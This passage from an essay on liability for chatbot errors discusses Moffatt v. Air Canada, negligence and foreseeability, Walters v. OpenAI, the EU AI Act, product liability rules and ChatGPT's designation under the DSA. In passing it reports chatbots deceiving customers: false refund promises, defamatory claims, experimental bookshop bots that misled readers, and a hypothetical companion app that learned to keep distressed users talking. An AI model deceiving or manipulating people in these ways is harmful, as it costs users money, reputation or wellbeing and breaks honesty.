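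Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The damages seem to be $20 too low. The table adds up the fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision.

| | Vancouver to Toronto | Toronto to Vancouver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price Moffatt paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,640.36 |
| Price with a bereavement fare | $464.23 | $505.25 | $969.48 |
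| Difference | $330.75 | $340.13 | $670.88 |

The decision gives $1,630.36 for the first total and $474.23 for the cheaper outbound flight. Both slips cost Moffatt $10.

Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Because Air Canada submitted so little evidence, the decision leaves open the harder question of whether a company can avoid liability by testing its chatbot carefully. A better-prepared company might show that it had tested its chatbot on thousands of questions and found very few errors. It could then argue that it had taken reasonable care, even though a customer who got one of the rare wrong answers lost just as much money.

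### Whether a company could have foreseen the error

Negligence law generally limits responsibility to harm that someone could reasonably have foreseen. The shoe shop can foresee that its chatbot will sometimes promise refunds, even though it can't foresee when or to which customers.

Courts often accept this broader kind of foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but Britain's highest court found the workmen's employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable.

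The American judge Learned Hand expressed the duty of care as a formula in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose cost, $B$, is lower than the probability of harm, $P$, multiplied by the size of the loss, $L$:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the shop's chatbot has 10,000 conversations about refunds each month. It makes a false promise in 0.5% of them, and each false promise costs a customer €100. The expected loss is 50 × €100, or €5,000 a month. If the shop could prevent nearly all of that loss with a €1,000 program that checks order dates, it would be negligent not to use it. The shop can make this calculation by testing the chatbot to estimate its error rate, without predicting the wording of any particular reply.

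Rane argues that developers should carry most of this duty. People predict each other's behaviour by imagining what the other person knows and wants, which works badly with AI. Developers can test their models at length and know to expect surprises, but they have little incentive to look for harm or publish what they find. The law already sets stricter standards for manufacturers, who know more about their products' defects than buyers do. Rane would start from presumptions against developers, who could rebut them by publishing how their models behave and having independent testers try the models on a representative sample of real uses.

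Rane's premise that answers to identical requests inevitably vary is wrong. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers by keeping the order of addition fixed, so a developer can't excuse a false answer by claiming that such variation is unavoidable.

A stronger objection is that any language model may write something false. If foreseeing this were enough to establish negligence, developers would be liable for every harmful error, however careful they had been. The objection applies less to the shop, which knows that customers will ask about refunds and can test those questions, than to OpenAI, which can't test every question about every person.

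### Warnings and the user's responsibility

An American court accepted a version of this objection in *Walters v. OpenAI*. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a real lawsuit, and it falsely said the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about errors and the journalist had not believed the claim. The judge also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply because it offered a system that could make such mistakes.

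Developers have a reasonable case for leaving some responsibility with users. A user knows what an answer is for and how much depends on it, while the developer usually doesn't. The lawyers who cited invented cases in a lawsuit against Avianca could have looked them up, and the judge fined them, not OpenAI. A developer that had to pay for every false sentence might also make its model refuse to answer many useful questions.

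But a warning helps only if the user has a practical way to check. The journalist could compare ChatGPT's account with the lawsuit. Moffatt was asking an airline about its own rules, and a customer who must read the policy page anyway gains little from the chatbot. A warning also doesn't protect people like Walters if a reader ignores it and repeats the accusation.

A court in Hamburg was stricter than the one in Georgia. In September 2025 it issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely claimed on X that the campaign group Campact received tax money. The two decisions don't directly contradict each other, because Grok posted its claim publicly, whereas ChatGPT gave its answer to one sceptical journalist, and the two countries' defamation laws differ.

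Courts can also divide the blame. In a lawsuit Rane cites over a fatal crash, Tesla argued that the driver should have been watching the road. Rane writes that the jury was unconvinced, but the jury assigned about two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla, which still had to pay a large sum.

When a shop rents its model from a developer, a customer can usually sue the shop, but the two companies may then dispute who pays in the end. Tessa's operators had a similar disagreement about what their contract allowed.

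### A product with no single purpose

Product law often starts from what a product is for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, give the example of geotextiles, synthetic fabrics that reinforce or drain the ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard if the fabric is for roads and another if it is for dams. They also cite a French court that cancelled the sale of a pony because it was two centimetres too tall for the competitions the buyer wanted it for, though most buyers wouldn't have minded the height.

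The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, takes the same approach. *Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, according to the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company therefore can't escape responsibility for an advertised use just by excluding it in the small print.

Testers of a program that sorts job applications know what to measure because they know its purpose. GPT-4 had no such purpose. Boine and Rolnick point out that it could play chess, badly, although OpenAI had not set out to teach it. The EU made a late attempt to fit such systems into a law about intended uses, which they compared to forcing a square peg into a round hole. They were writing about a draft, but the final Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, which it defines by their ability to perform "a wide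 range of distinct tasks".

The difficulty shrinks once a company uses the model for a specific purpose. The shoe shop's chatbot is meant to answer customers' questions about shoes and orders correctly, even if the model behind it can also write sonnets, so a false promise of a refund counts as a failure to do that.

### Which programs the EU counts as AI

The AI Act covers only AI systems, so lawmakers had to distinguish them from ordinary software. According to the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". An AI system must be able to infer how to produce its outputs.

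The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) apply this to examples. Spreadsheets, database filters and other programs that follow fixed human-written rules fall outside the Act, as the three-rule refund bot presumably would. Language models fall inside it, but so do early expert systems for medical diagnosis, which apply rules that people encoded from doctors' knowledge. The Commission includes these systems because they draw logical conclusions from their rules, though it is hard to distinguish that from following the rules. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) finds no obvious logic in the examples and considers the recital itself contradictory. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

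Whether software meets the AI Act's definition of AI does not depend on how much harm it can do. The Commission lists software that calculates an average from a survey as an example of what the definition excludes. Robodebt also relied on averaging, so a European copy of it would probably fall outside the Act, although other laws would still apply. The guidelines also exclude some uses of regression, an old statistical method. That could affect programs like COMPAS, which Boine and Rolnick describe as mainly a regression.

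Most AI systems that meet the Act's definition face no requirements under it either. The heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as hiring. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed those duties until December 2, 2027, or until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

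### Manipulation and misleading sales

The Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025, and the amendment did not postpone it. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban covers an AI system only if it uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, and that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes that the ban does not cover lawful persuasion.

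According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act's ban on manipulation applies even when nobody intended it. The ban could therefore cover a companion app that learned in training to keep distressed users talking, if the harm were serious enough. It would probably not cover the chatbots in the experimental bookshop, which deceived readers and changed about a third of their choices, because a disappointing novel is not a significant harm.

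Ordinary consumer law fits the bookshop case better. Boine and Rolnick explain that under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a practice is misleading if it leads someone to buy something they would not otherwise have bought, for instance by misdescribing the product. An invented award could easily do this, and the directive doesn't require serious harm.

EU law on misleading commercial practices doesn't require intent. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which UPC, a Hungarian cable company, had told a customer the wrong end date for a billing period. The customer cancelled too late and paid for two services at once. The court held that a single mistaken statement to a single customer could be a misleading practice, even if it was unintentional and the customer could have found the right date elsewhere. A European shop whose chatbot misstated the refund period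 would find it hard to defend itself by arguing that nobody wrote the sentence.

Regulators have used the same kind of law against developers. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, began investigating whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings. Such warnings are easy to add but may change little, since even a clear warning and labels had a small and uncertain effect on the readers in the bookshop.

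### Liability without negligence

The EU's new product liability directive (2024/2853) applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology is too complex for the person to prove a defect, a court can presume one when it seems likely. These rules remove much of the difficulty with foreseeability, although a manufacturer can still defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

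The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial loss, so it wouldn't have helped Moffatt. Someone whose eating disorder worsened after advice like Tessa's might have a claim.

Even that is uncertain, because the directive does not count information as a product. In an earlier case, an Austrian newspaper printed a health tip to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed it had a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer could argue that its answers are information too. An injured user could reply that a chatbot produces the advice itself, while a newspaper only carries advice somebody wrote, so a chatbot's bad advice is a defect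 in the software. The user's argument seems stronger to the extent that the same fault keeps producing dangerous answers, but the courts have not yet decided.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

Lawsuits deal with one false answer at a time, but the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online services to examine the risks they create for society. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under this law, Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) reports. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had declared 159.1 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* notes that it is the first generative AI service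 in this group.

OpenAI has four months to comply, and must then assess and reduce systemic risks, including effects on elections and consumer protection (Law Society of Ireland, *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA*, 2026). This approach suits a language model because an auditor can measure how often ChatGPT gives a wrong voting deadline without predicting which voter will see it. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of its ads, which would help outsiders look for a bias towards advertisers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. None of these duties entitles a customer who relied on a false answer to compensation.

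### What consumer groups asked for in 2023

The publicly funded Norwegian Consumer Council demanded much of this seven months after ChatGPT's release. Its report *Ghost in the machine* (2023) warned that generative AI could mislead consumers through plausible errors, human-like language and hidden advertising, and urged authorities to enforce existing law at once instead of waiting for the AI Act. Consumer groups from 14 European countries made the same appeal to their own authorities the day the report came out, according to BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023).

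| Demand in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tell consumers when they are dealing with generative AI | Met by the AI Act, which makes an exception where this is obvious |
| Enforce existing law without waiting | Partly met, for example by Italy's DeepSeek case |
| Ban some manipulative techniques, possibly including first-person language and emojis | Partly met: the AI Act bans techniques that cause significant harm, but chatbots may still write "I" |
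| Publish risk assessments and allow independent audits | Required of ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, but not of every chatbot |
| Disclose commercial influence on answers | Hidden paid promotion is illegal, but outsiders can rarely see a system prompt |
| Let consumers deal with a person at no extra cost | Since June 2026, a right to human help for financial services sold at a distance |
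| Make it easy to hold companies liable | Partly met by the new product liability rules, which leave out financial loss |

The Council had also wanted changes to a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive. The draft required consumers to prove that a company was at fault, and the Council objected that few people have the technical and legal knowledge to do so. It asked for liability without fault and for companies to carry the burden of proof. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. A European who lost a few hundred euros as Moffatt did would still have to rely mainly on national contract and consumer law.
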